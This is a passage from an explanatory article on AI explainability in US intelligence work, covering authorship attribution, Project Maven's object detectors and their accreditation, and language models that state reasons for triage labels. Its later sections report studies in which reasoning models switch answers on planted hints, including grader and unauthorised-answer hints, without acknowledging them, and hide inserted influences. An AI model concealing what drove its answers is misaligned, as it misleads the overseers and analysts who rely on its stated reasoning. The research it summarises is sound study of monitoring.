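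These measures protect the people whose texts the researchers used, but not someone whom an agency later tries to identify, unless that person uses the rewriting software. The competition may leave writers who don't use it worse off, because it also trains attribution systems to identify people who disguise their writing. Striebel and colleagues chose frame semantics partly because it is hard for adversaries to evade, and it would be just as hard for a dissident.

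Even the program's final privacy target, a 70 percent cut in recognition, leaves a considerable risk. Suppose an attribution system recognises 90 percent of a writer's long texts, the Phase 3 target. The cut would reduce this to 27 percent. If the writer published five rewritten texts and the system's chance of recognising each was independent, the probability that it would recognise at least one is 1 − 0.73⁵, or about 79 percent.

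IARPA also wanted all of one person's rewritten texts to seem to be by the same author, but not the real one. This makes a pseudonym more believable, but it also makes the texts easier to link to each other. Someone who traced one text to the writer by other means could then trace the rest.

Explanations have the same double use. If an explanation shows which habits identify a writer, the writer can change them and an investigator can look for them. Agencies could also use the privacy software for their own texts. Striebel and colleagues say their system should allow people to distribute information without revealing its source.

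IARPA does not usually deploy its own systems. Defense One reports that about 70 percent of IARPA's completed research goes to other government partners, which adapt the tools to their own needs. The 2024 fact sheet says IARPA was already looking for ways to transfer HIATUS technology early, but does not name the receiving agencies or say whom they would use it to identify.

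## Project Maven and object recognition in imagery

The best-documented image-recognition models in use come from Project Maven, not from IARPA's research programs. The Pentagon started Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video.

The military was filming more than its staff could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, describes how five people could stare at drone video all day and still miss a lot. Satellites make the problem worse. The satellite company Maxar estimates that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

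Maven's computer vision models are object detectors. The network in the solar farm example gave one set of class scores for a site, whereas an object detector also locates each object by drawing a box around it, and gives each box a category and a score. In video, it typically does this separately for every frame.

Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team had trouble with the models when it first tried them in Somalia. The models recognised an object in some frames and missed it in others, so the markings flickered. If a detector finds a truck in 80 percent of frames and the video runs at 30 frames per second, the box is missing from about six frames every second. The models also marked far too many things, and the analysts soon stopped using them.

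The team then sent someone who understood drone video to work alongside the analysts. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a coloured blob. A blob could cover a weapon on the person's shoulder that a box would leave visible. The first success came when a model detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen, although Manson says the technology remained unreliable for years afterwards.

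### Who runs Maven

The name Maven now refers to both the recognition models and a software platform that displays their results. Google worked on the project at first but left in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir then built Maven Smart System, a map-based platform that combines detections with other intelligence and helps users plan strikes.

In 2022 the Pentagon split responsibility for the project. Its Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licences and managed its text functions. The NGA, which analyses imagery for both the military and the intelligence community, got the imagery work, including the production of the models. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a web page on its use of AI, dates this transfer to January 2023. ("GEOINT" is geospatial intelligence, meaning intelligence from imagery and maps.)

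By August 2024 the agency's part, NGA Maven, was a program of record, with a formal place in the Pentagon's budget. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the same status for Maven Smart System and gave the Chief Digital and AI Office full oversight of it. His order concerned the platform, so the NGA presumably still produces the imagery models.

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directed the NGA until 2025, said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025) that NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, more than twice as many as in January of that year. CSIS estimates that the platform has about 80,000 users in 2026, but it extrapolated this figure from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

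According to CSIS, the United States used the platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. It is unclear how many of those targets were first detected by computer vision. Manson points out that the pace may not be due to AI, and planners had probably chosen some of the targets before the war.

### From an image to a report

Before a model can detect objects in new images, people have to label training images. Whitworth told reporters that a person identifies an object in the image and labels it in a form the model can learn from (Defense One, 2024). The NGA planned to buy more than $700 million worth of this labelling from industry.

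A new image then goes through roughly these steps:

1. A satellite or drone collects the image, and the system runs it through one or more models.
2. The model outputs a box, a category and a class score for each object it finds. A threshold on the score determines which detections to keep.
3. The platform shows the object in a yellow box on the user's screen, with a label.
4. A person checks the label and accepts or rejects it.
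5. An analyst records the observation in a searchable archive and may use it in a report. A military user can instead select the object as a target and compare weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike.

The second step describes how object detectors generally work. The thresholds in Maven's models are not public.

CSIS describes the box, the label and the human check, but does not say whether users see a class score, a heat map or any other reason for the label. Neither do Manson's interviews. Maven may still have explanation tools. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a Georgetown University study of how the platform came about, leaves out the details of the system because the military still uses it. Whitworth said in 2025 that the NGA was running at least three tests of models that turn a computer vision result into text. Such text might give a reason for the label or only describe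 the scene.

The bounding box is useful even without an explanation of the classification, because it shows the analyst where to look. If the image is sharp, she can see for herself whether the object is a tank. This is harder with a radar image or a vehicle only a few pixels long.

The analyst can also compare the detection with other intelligence on the same map. The version of the platform at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. An intercepted radio call from the same field is evidence that a tank is there, though it does not explain why the model chose "tank". For many decisions, such corroborating evidence is more valuable than an explanation of the model's choice, provided it comes from an independent source.

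Whitworth described an Army goal of making a thousand decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. In an exercise, a targeting cell of 20 people using Maven performed as well as one with more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. If 20 people made a thousand decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That would leave little time to study an explanation of the model's classification.

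Checking every detection would take even more people. Whitworth said the NGA receives millions of detections a day. If it received two million and a person spent ten seconds on each, the work would fill almost 700 eight-hour shifts. CSIS says analysts remain responsible for validating the labels, but does not say what share anyone checks individually.

Manson, reporting in 2023 and 2024, found that people were involved at six points in the military's decision process. With Maven Smart System, computers were taking over at three of them, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor. People still made the final decision to strike.

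### How accurate the models are

Few accuracy figures for Maven are public. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an early figure of about 80 percent from Defense One. The first model reached this accuracy in identifying people, vehicles and types of building in video from ScanEagle drones, a week after combat trials began in the Middle East in December 2017.

The best-known comparison of Maven with people comes from Bloomberg's 2024 reporting. According to The Kyiv Independent's account of that reporting, soldiers correctly identified a tank in various types of imagery 84 percent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 percent. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to 30 percent.

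Manson's account suggests that snow was such a problem because the models had not been adapted to it, or to Ukraine or tanks, when Russia invaded in February 2022. US staff gathered more satellite images and pressed technology companies to retrain the models overnight. They used the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv as training data, and the models began to find vehicles. It is unclear how much of this retraining came before the tests that Bloomberg reported.

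The Bloomberg figures also leave out several things an analyst would need to know:

- They do not include false alarms. If a model finds 60 of 100 tanks and wrongly marks 20 other vehicles, 75 percent of its "tank" boxes are right. If it wrongly marks 540, only 10 percent are.
- They do not show how well the soldiers did in snow. A white tank on a white field is hard for anyone to see, so the gap between people and Maven may have grown less than the drop to 30 percent suggests.
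- They do not state what counted as a correct answer. Researchers often require the model's box to overlap sufficiently with the true one, and measure this by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 3 pixels, share 70 pixels and cover 130, which gives 0.54. This would pass a threshold of 0.5 but fail one of 0.75.

A model that is less accurate than a soldier can still help him. If the figures are hit rates and the two make their mistakes independently, together they would find about 94 percent of the tanks (1 − 0.16 × 0.40). The real gain would be smaller because some tanks are hard for both to spot, but the example of the person in the bushes shows that a model can find what people overlook.

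The benefit disappears if the soldier defers to the model. Under the formula for blindly accepted advice in the section on DARPA's program, a soldier who took the model's answer in 40 percent of cases would drop from 84 to about 74 percent.

No accuracy figure for Maven after 2024 appears to be public. The NGA's web page lists improving the models "to meet or exceed human" performance among Maven's key objectives, but gives no numbers. In 2025 Whitworth said that nothing in targeting is more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants. The measurement he gave was an 80 percent reduction in the delay in running the models over a year, which does not show how accurately they identify objects.

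CSIS reports that, by all accounts, the platform has improved dramatically since 2024. The 60 percent figure is therefore probably out of date, but outsiders cannot tell by how much. Newer uses have also brought problems. When developers tried Maven's models on small unmanned boats, spray on the camera lens could make a model lose track of a ship.

### What the NGA offers in place of an explanation

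In August 2024, Whitworth announced a program to accredit imagery models. In remarks to the Defense Writers Group (2024), he connected it to positive identification, the military's term for being certain enough of what an object is before acting on it. He said a mistake might require "some sort of an apology" on behalf of the nation or an alliance. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) also quotes this passage.

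According to NGA (2024), the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM) program evaluates the methodology and robustness of procedures for developing and testing models. Accreditors therefore appear to review how developers tested a model rather than test it themselves. A model that is wrong fairly often could still be accredited if its developers had measured and reported its errors properly.

GovCIO's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development* quotes Whitworth as saying that the common standards cover distinction, accuracy, precision and locational error. Locational error matters greatly for targeting, since a weapon aimed at a correctly labeled object could hit the house next door if the recorded location is wrong.

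The NGA also developed criteria for a "model card", which is usually a short document on a model's purpose, training data and performance. A good card for an imagery model would break the results down by region, season and sensor, so that a user could look up how well the model performs in snow. Whitworth did not describe the criteria in any detail, so it is unclear whether a model has to pass separate tests for each condition.

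By May 2025, nine months after the announcement, the agency had accredited two models. NGA Maven used one, and another member of the intelligence community had developed the other. Whitworth wanted the process to be quick and repeatable. In 2024 he had said that he expected an accredited model behind any "confirm" or "probable" identification on a geospatial intelligence system, but declined to say whether companies would have to take part.

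Industry's role has since grown. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reports that Brett Markham, the NGA's deputy director, said the agency "neither has the time nor the expertise" to build the most advanced models from scratch. He asked companies to supply them, starting with an accreditation campaign for computer vision models that was due to run until 21 July 2026. As the NGA relies more on models it did not build, it depends more on accreditation to find out how good they are.

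Training is meant to help users judge the results. The NGA's course on responsible AI teaches people who build or use these models to assess the risks, and ends with a signed pledge to develop or use AI responsibly. An official quoted on the agency's web page said that AI can confuse and mislead people, so they need ways of "translating between the two" or a good understanding of where AI will succeed. The course and the model card mainly help users understand where it will succeed.

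### Whether testing is enough

The NGA presents these measures as ways to make models trustworthy, not as a replacement for explanations. But they fit a general argument that measured reliability matters more than the reason for any single decision. An analyst wants to know how likely it is that the object is a tank, and she can estimate that from good test results but not from a heat map.

In an invented example, one vehicle in ten in an area is a tank, and a model wrongly marks 1 percent of the other vehicles as tanks. The model finds 90 percent of the tanks in clear weather but only 30 percent in snow.

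| Weather | Tanks found | Chance that a vehicle marked "tank" is one | Chance that an unmarked vehicle is a tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 91% | 1% |
| Snow | 30% | 77% | 7% |

In snow, a box is still fairly good evidence of a tank, but the absence of a box is much weaker evidence against one. In clear weather, an unmarked vehicle is almost certainly not a tank, while in snow it still has close to the original 10 percent chance of being one. No explanation of a detection could warn the analyst about this, because the missed tanks have no detections to explain. This is the best reason to put testing first.

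Test results, however, apply only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose 5 percent of the test images show snow. The model in the example would find 87 percent of the tanks in the whole test, which almost completely hides its weakness in snow. If an agency then used the model in a place where 80 percent of the images show snow, the model would find 42 percent of the tanks. An average can also hide errors tied to the time of day, like those in the TrojAI study of military facilities.

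Testing each condition separately solves this only for the conditions that testers think of, and it takes a lot of data. If a model makes no mistakes on n independent test images, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is under 1 percent therefore takes about 300 images without a mistake. Doing this for every combination of 10 regions, 4 seasons and 5 sensors would take 60,000 labelled images. Whitworth described labelling as an additional tax on the time of analysts who already have to record their own observations.

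New models also appear faster than anyone can run such tests. In Ukraine, the US military wanted retrained models overnight. The NGA has since developed a system that lets units in the field train a model for their own needs in hours or days instead of months. Accrediting the development process could help, as a good process might produce many acceptable models. But accreditation would be weaker evidence about any one model than a test of that model.

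Deception is even harder to test for, because an adversary can look for whatever the tests left out. Testers can include decoys they know about but not ones they have never seen, and the same is true of a trojan's trigger. Whitworth expects "very clever adversaries" to confound both the training data and the models, but he trusts analysts with 10 to 40 years of experience to notice and have the model recalibrated.

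These are good objections to relying on tests alone, but they do not show that a heat map would solve the problem. If a model mistakes an inflatable tank for a real one, the map will probably highlight the fake turret, just as it would highlight a real turret. The analyst would learn more from a thermal image that shows no engine heat, or from the absence of tracks leading to the vehicle.

Explanations are more useful earlier, when developers are deciding where a model is safe to use. If developers learned from explanations that the model recognised tanks mainly as dark shapes on pale ground, they could predict errors on dark soil, even without the images they would need to test it there. However, the experiments with hospital tags and blurred backgrounds showed that existing methods easily miss a cue that nobody suspects, so developers should use explanations as a source of ideas for further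 tests.

The public cannot judge the tests or the explanations. Manson says a real debate about Maven needs concrete examples of where a model is reliable, where it isn't, and when the military decided not to rely on it. In her view, an assurance that a human will always decide is not enough.

### Machine-generated reports

Some NGA products now reach readers without human work on them. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, which appears to date from 2025, reports that the agency marks them with a standard notice containing the words "machine-generated GEOINT". Whitworth said that military commanders, the defense secretary and the president need to know that a product is machine-generated so they can assess the risk and ask further questions.

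The notice includes a matrix that shows which steps a machine carried out, such as interpreting the image or only distributing the product. Software fills in the matrix for each product. The NGA would not release a picture of the notice or its full text.

The distinction in the matrix is useful because, if a machine interpreted the image as well as distributing the report, the reader may be the first person to consider whether the identification is right. If the machine only distributed the report, an analyst may still have identified the object. But Whitworth described the notice as giving the origin of a product, and he did not mention an error rate or a reason for the identification. With only the origin, a president who reads that no human hands touched a report has reason to be careful but cannot judge how likely the identification is to be wrong.

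Language models could add another step between the image and the reader. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. A report that says armoured vehicles are gathering near a border might combine hundreds of detections, and its reader could check the claim only if the report linked to them.

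How much human review remains is partly a matter of policy and partly unclear. Whitworth said that in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, a model may need to be "humble enough to accept that a human needs to double check". He also wanted experienced analysts to keep refining the models, but that form of review comes too late for reports that have already gone out. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief also says that some AI-generated products go to senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, and that agencies have not yet settled how to validate AI-assisted analysis or how much confidence to attach to it.

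Whitworth's successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, has kept the same general position. In Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026), she says humans remain in the loop "on decisions that matter the most". The article does not report which decisions those are. In May 2026 the agency was still finalising the framework that is supposed to cover its AI governance.

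## Language models that state reasons for their classifications

A large language model produces text, so a user who asks it to classify a report can also ask it for a reason. It might label a report "urgent" and add that the report describes an attack planned for tonight. The stated reason may not describe how the model arrived at the label, even though it looks much more like an analyst's explanation than a heat map does.

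### What agencies use language models for

The CIA's Osiris is probably the best-known system. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies used it. Osiris writes annotated summaries of open-source data (unclassified material that is public or commercially available) and has a chatbot for further questions. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said it used models from several commercial providers but would not name them. *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* (Collins, 2026) describes Osiris as in use across the 18 agencies in August 2026.

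ChatDIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency's chatbot, was the first such chatbot on the top-secret network JWICS, according to Breaking Defense's *DIA centralizes AI efforts with Digital Modernization Accelerator*. The agency began with a small deployment in autumn, apparently in 2025, and expanded it that December. Its chief AI officer, Major General Robert Kinney, next wants to combine the agency's applications into agents, programs that carry out tasks semi-autonomously. The article does not describe how users check ChatDIA's answers.

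In April 2026, CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis said that AI "co-workers" would be part of all the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that they would draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts against the agency's standards for sound analysis, and help sort information and flag trends for people to review. Ellis said the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". He also said that in 2025 the CIA used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor describes that report as written without human involvement.

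Of these tasks, only triage, or sorting material by how soon someone should read it, is classification. A reader can compare a bad summary or draft with the documents behind it, but a report wrongly labelled "routine" may never reach a reader. Suppose a model sorts 10,000 reports a day and labels 200 urgent. Analysts will read the reasons for those 200. Any warnings it missed are among the other 9,800, and the reasons for those labels help only if someone regularly reads a sample of them.

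Officials have described the use of language models for summaries and drafts in more detail than their use for triage, so it is unclear how much sorting agencies already leave to them. The Cipher Brief reports that the National Security Agency uses automatic translation and speaker identification in more than 90 languages to narrow down millions of intercepts, but does not mention these systems giving reasons for their results.

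Their comments on checking the output are mostly general. Mulchandani said that because these models "hallucinate", or make things up, people should treat them like a "crazy, drunk friend", who may have real insight but is biased and prone to fibbing. Ellis has said that CIA analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite what AI gives them. In June 2026, CIA Director John Ratcliffe said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports his promise that the agency would take risks and correct its course, though it can correct its course only if it notices the errors.

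The Office of the Director of National Intelligence signed a standard for citations in December 2024, which Federal News Network reports covers both classification models and generative AI. Pangea Research, which trains its readers in open-source work, explains that the same model can give a different result with a different version, prompt or setting, so a reader needs these details to judge the output. A citation with these details helps the reader judge the tool in general, but it does not give the reason for a particular label.

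### How a language model assigns a category

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities for the next token. A program picks a token, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

To classify a report, the user supplies the text with a list of labels and asks for one of them. If the labels are "urgent" and "routine" and each is a single token, the class score for "urgent" is

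p(urgent) = exp(z_u) / [exp(z_u) + exp(z_r)]

where z_u and z_r are the raw numbers for the two labels. If they are 5.4 and 5.0, the score is 0.60. Only the difference of 0.4 matters, as with any softmax score.

The model produces its reason in the same way, one token at a time. This process does not read out the calculation that led to the label. The model has learned from many texts in which people justify their decisions, so it can write a plausible justification whether or not it matches that calculation. If a chatbot adds that it is 90 percent sure, that figure is also generated text and may differ from the class score.

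It makes a difference whether the label or the reason comes first. When the label comes first, the probability of the whole output is

P(label | report) × P(reason | report, label)

The vertical bar means "given". The reason cannot have influenced the label because it did not exist when the model produced the label. When the reason comes first, the probability is

P(reason | report) × P(label | report, reason)

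When a language model writes its reason before its label, the reason can affect the label. But the model still has the whole report it is classifying as input, so details that the reason leaves out can affect the label too. Developers train reasoning models to work this way, writing out long reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer.

### A label that depends on the source's name

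Suppose a newspaper reports that dockworkers are unloading crates of missile parts and that trucks will take the crates away tonight. A model labels the report "urgent" and explains that the weapons will move within hours. An analyst reads the report and finds that it does say this.

She then changes only the newspaper's name, to the Coastal Post. The model now labels the report "routine", with the stated reason that it "rests on a single unconfirmed observation". Like the first reason, this is true of both versions. Neither reason mentions the newspaper, although only its name changed.

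The name may be a legitimate factor. If the Gazette has a much better record, an analyst would also take its report more seriously, and only the stated reason is at fault. But the name is a spurious cue if the model has learned to associate it with a particular country or with more dramatic news. The analyst cannot tell from the two stated reasons which is the case.

The flip does not show that the name mattered more than the missiles. Suppose the difference between the raw numbers was 0.4 with the Gazette and −0.4 with the Post. The score for "urgent" then falls from 0.60 to 0.40, and the label changes. In a report with stronger evidence, the same change of name might reduce the difference from 2.9 to 2.1 and the score from 0.95 to 0.89. The label would stay the same, although the name had just as much effect on the raw numbers. Counting flips therefore misses some of a cue's influence,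 and comparing scores is better when the system provides them.

A single report is also weak evidence, because a language model that picks tokens at random can label the same text differently on a second run. The analyst could swap the names in 200 reports and also run the 200 originals twice. If 30 labels changed after the swap and 16 changed between the two runs of the originals, the names would account for only about 14 of the changes.

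### The hint test

Researchers use a similar method to measure how often written reasoning leaves out something that changed the answer. An early version comes from Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that models could rationalise answers that really came from superficial cues in the prompt, as *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts. The test now usually goes like this:

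1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for instance that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the one in the hint.
4. Count how often the written reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the number from step 4 divided by the number from step 3. Step 3 is necessary because reasoning that doesn't mention a hint is still faithful if the hint had no effect.

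Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used six kinds of hint in its 2025 study of reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the faithfulness rates as 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so an analyst should not take length as a sign of candour. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly, and then the gains levelled off.

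Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. He used 498 exam questions and the same six kinds of hint, though he worded some of them more explicitly. The overall rate was 69.7 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate, at 89.9 percent, followed by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at 84.9 percent. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest, at 39.7 percent. In the two families where he tested an older and a newer model, the newer one had the higher rate, but a model's size had almost no relation to its rate.

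These are the results for the five hints that consisted of added text. The shares of runs are calculated from Young's counts, with 5,976 runs for each hint.

| What the hint claimed | Runs in which the answer switched to the hint | Faithfulness rate | Runs with a switch that the reasoning did not acknowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named type of expert believes this answer | 34% | 53.9% | 16% |
| The model gave this answer before | 11% | 35.5% | 7% |
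| The question's metadata contains this answer | 26% | 69.9% | 8% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 47% | 77.7% | 11% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 54% | 79.4% | 11% |

The last column probably matters most to an analyst. Reasoning was least faithful about the model's supposed earlier answer, but that hint rarely changed the answer. The expert's opinion, the hint most like the newspaper's name, caused an unacknowledged switch in about one run in six. Applying that figure to triage would be risky, because the urgency of a report is partly a matter of judgement, which may leave more room for such cues than an exam question with a correct answer that a good model can often work out.

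The rates also depend heavily on how faithfulness is judged. Young's main method used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the written reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. His second method first searched for phrases such as "professor believes" and accepted any match as faithful, then sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. For the expert hint, the first method gave a rate of 53.9 percent and the second 97.3 percent.

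Most of that gap probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor, goes on to a technical argument and ends at the professor's answer. Such reasoning shows that the hint was present, but not that it determined the answer. Similarly, an analyst who reads a reason beginning "the Gazette reports that" learns little about how much the newspaper's name influenced the classification. Young did not check either method against human labels, so it is hard to know which is more accurate.

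Comparisons between studies are unreliable. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39 percent of the answers it influenced in Anthropic's study and 74.8 percent in Young's. Young attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Even by his figure, the reasoning failed to acknowledge the hint in about a quarter of these answers.

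A user who sees only the final answer may learn even less. Young searched for keywords separately in the reasoning and in the final answer. On average, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, but this may be too strong. His prompt told them to select exactly one answer, so some answers may have been too short to contain reasons. In either case, an agency that stores only the label and a one-sentence reason discards the text most likely to mention such a cue.

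The test also covers only cues that researchers add. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without adding cues. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to logically contradictory questions but supports it with different arguments. An analyst could ask whether report A is more urgent than report B, then whether B is more urgent than A. If the model answers yes both times and stresses the date in one case and the location in the other, at least one of the reasons is a rationalisation. Reasoning models were more faithful than others in that study, but not entirely faithful.

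### The case for stated reasons

An analyst can check stated reasons against the document, which is one clear advantage over heat maps. If a stated reason is that the trucks leave tonight, she can look for the sentence that says so. This catches invented facts. Citations played a similar role in the chatbot experiment described in the section on DARPA's program, where they helped people tell correct claims from incorrect ones.

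Even when a model's stated reason matches the document, the document may be wrong. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, points out that analysts work with incomplete, ambiguous and often contradictory information, and quotes former CIA director Michael Hayden: "If it were a fact, it wouldn't be intelligence." The model also may not have used the sentence it cites. As with the descriptions of writing style in the HIATUS program, a reason can be true of the text without explaining the model's decision.

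A better argument for reasoning models is that their written reasoning is sometimes part of the computation. A model produces each token from the text so far, so it can write down an intermediate result and use it later. Researchers test this by removing or altering parts of the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied considerably from task to task.

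*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) also found large differences between models. It measured how often a model's reasoning was necessary to its answer, using 100 cases for each of four artificial tasks. In one task, models classified reviews with conflicting cues, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story". The reasoning was necessary in 35 percent of these cases for Claude Opus, 30 percent for GPT-OSS-120B and 28 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. With only 100 cases, the differences among these three could easily be due to chance. But for MiniMax-M2.5, the reasoning was necessary in at least 66 percent of cases on every task, and in every case for reviews with a single cue.

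A report with some signs of urgency and some signs of unreliability is much like such a review. For three of the four models, most of the written reasoning about the report might therefore be unnecessary for classifying it. The reasoning could still describe the right factors, since a model can reach the same answer by a shorter route, but an analyst could not assume that the text had produced the label.

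A model may need its written steps to reach an answer and still leave out a hint that influenced the answer decisively. MiniMax-M2.5, one of the 12 models in Young's study, had a faithfulness rate of 73.1 percent, only slightly above the average. A test that removes steps therefore cannot replace one that adds hints.

Some researchers argue that written reasoning does not have to be complete to be useful. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who distinguish reasoning that mirrors the computation exactly from reasoning that correlates with the behaviour a monitor is looking for. Correlation is a much lower standard. It may be enough for an agency looking for groups of suspicious labels, but it is not enough for an analyst who has to decide about a single report. For example, if the reasoning behind hundreds of "urgent" labels mentions the same newspaper, the agency should investigate, even if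 the reasoning in many other cases leaves the newspaper out.

### The case against relying on them

The main danger is that fluent reasons make a label more convincing than it should be. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), also in *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. It adds that coherent explanations and confident language can mimic human reasoning. The experiment with explanations written by a language model, described in the section on DARPA's program, also suggests this danger.

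A model's reasoning may also omit some influences more often than others. Young describes work by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. Its reasoning acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. If something similar happens in triage, a source's good reputation could raise the labels of many reports without appearing among the stated reasons. An analyst would then overestimate how much of the evidence came from the reports' content, and might count the source's reputation again in her own assessment.

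Asking a model to explain its answer afterwards may not reveal what influenced it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted an instruction into a model's reasoning to leave an expected item, such as Einstein, out of its answer, along with a justification. Some justifications were mild, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had adopted Einstein's name, and others expressed hatred of humans. Overall, the inserted reasoning affected the answers, but the models did not report its influence afterwards. An analyst is therefore better off reading the original reasoning than asking the model to explain its answer later.

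A proposal published in The Cipher Brief would use AI tools to record each step of an analyst's work in a searchable, auditable log, because finished reports usually leave out the alternatives the analyst considered and the biases she weighed. The log would be useful for finding out which documents and prompts went into a judgment. For the steps a language model carried out, however, it would contain the model's stated reasons, with their omissions.

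Another option is to have the model do less. Lyu and colleagues, whose work Young summarises, had a model translate a question into a short program and then ran the program to get the answer. In triage, the model could fill in a form with entries such as whether the report mentions weapons and whether it gives a date within 48 hours. A fixed rule would then assign the label:

urgent = weapons AND (date within 48 hours)

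The rule and the two entries are now the complete reason for the label, so the newspaper's name can affect the result only by changing how the model fills in the form. An analyst can check each entry against the report. How the model reads the text remains a black box, like the low-level features in UCLA's scene graphs. Young also notes that this approach does not extend to open-ended questions that nobody can translate into a program, and many judgements about urgency may be of that kind.

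### What internal methods add

All of these tests compare a model's outputs. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Parcalabescu and Frank objected in 2024 that existing tests of faithfulness can be seen as measuring consistency, not how the model works internally. Someone who has the model's weights can also examine or edit its internal activity.

One common technique, activation patching, would work like this on the two versions of the harbour report:

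1. Run the model on the Gazette version and store its internal activity.
2. Run it on the Post version.
3. Run the Post version again, but at one layer and one word, replace the activity with the stored activity from the first run.
4. Measure how far the result moves back towards "urgent".

If D is the difference between the raw numbers for "urgent" and "routine", the share of the effect that the replacement restores is

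(D_patched − D_Post) / (D_Gazette − D_Post)

In the example, D is 0.4 for the Gazette and −0.4 for the Post. If replacing the activity at the newspaper's name in the tenth layer raises D from −0.4 to 0.2, the share is 0.6 / 0.8, or 75 percent. Most of the name's effect can therefore pass through that point in the network.

The analyst already knew from swapping the names that the newspaper mattered. Patching shows where in the model the newspaper's name influences the label, and researchers can then study what the activity there represents. They could train a linear probe on that activity to see whether it distinguishes reliable newspapers from unreliable ones, or newspapers of one country from those of another. A difference in reliability would suggest a sensible reason that the model left out of its explanation, while a difference in country would suggest a spurious cue. But a probe shows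 only that the information is present, so researchers would still have to edit that information in the model and see whether the label changed.

Young mentions two further uses of internal methods. Studies with probes have examined whether a model's internal activity contains information about whether an answer is correct that the written reasoning leaves out. This could help with triage, since a sign that a label is doubtful would be useful even if nobody could translate it into a reason. In the other use, researchers make the model unlearn one step of its reasoning and check whether its answer changes. If the model no longer held that the trucks' departure made the report urgent but still answered "urgent", the label probably did not depend on the stated reason. A changed answer is harder to interpret than an unchanged one, because the edit could also have damaged something else in the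 model.

These methods are still far from being able to identify a model's reasons in general. Patching needs a pair of inputs that differ in the suspected cue, a probe needs labelled examples, and sparse autoencoders did not reveal even a planted trigger in the TrojAI experiments. Access is another obstacle, because Osiris used models from commercial providers and it is not publicly known whether the CIA can inspect their weights. Swapping a name in a report and running the model again requires only the ability to submit reports, not access to the weights.

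## What the rules require agencies to explain

No public US rule in force in late 2026 appears to require an intelligence agency to explain why a network assigned a particular label. Older rules, however, have long required analysts to explain their own judgments. When an analyst relies on a network's label, these rules matter more than most of the newer ones about AI.

### Directive 203

The main rule is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The directive binds all of them and covers their analytic products, such as an assessment for the president. It probably does not cover a neural network's label that only moves an image up an analyst's queue.

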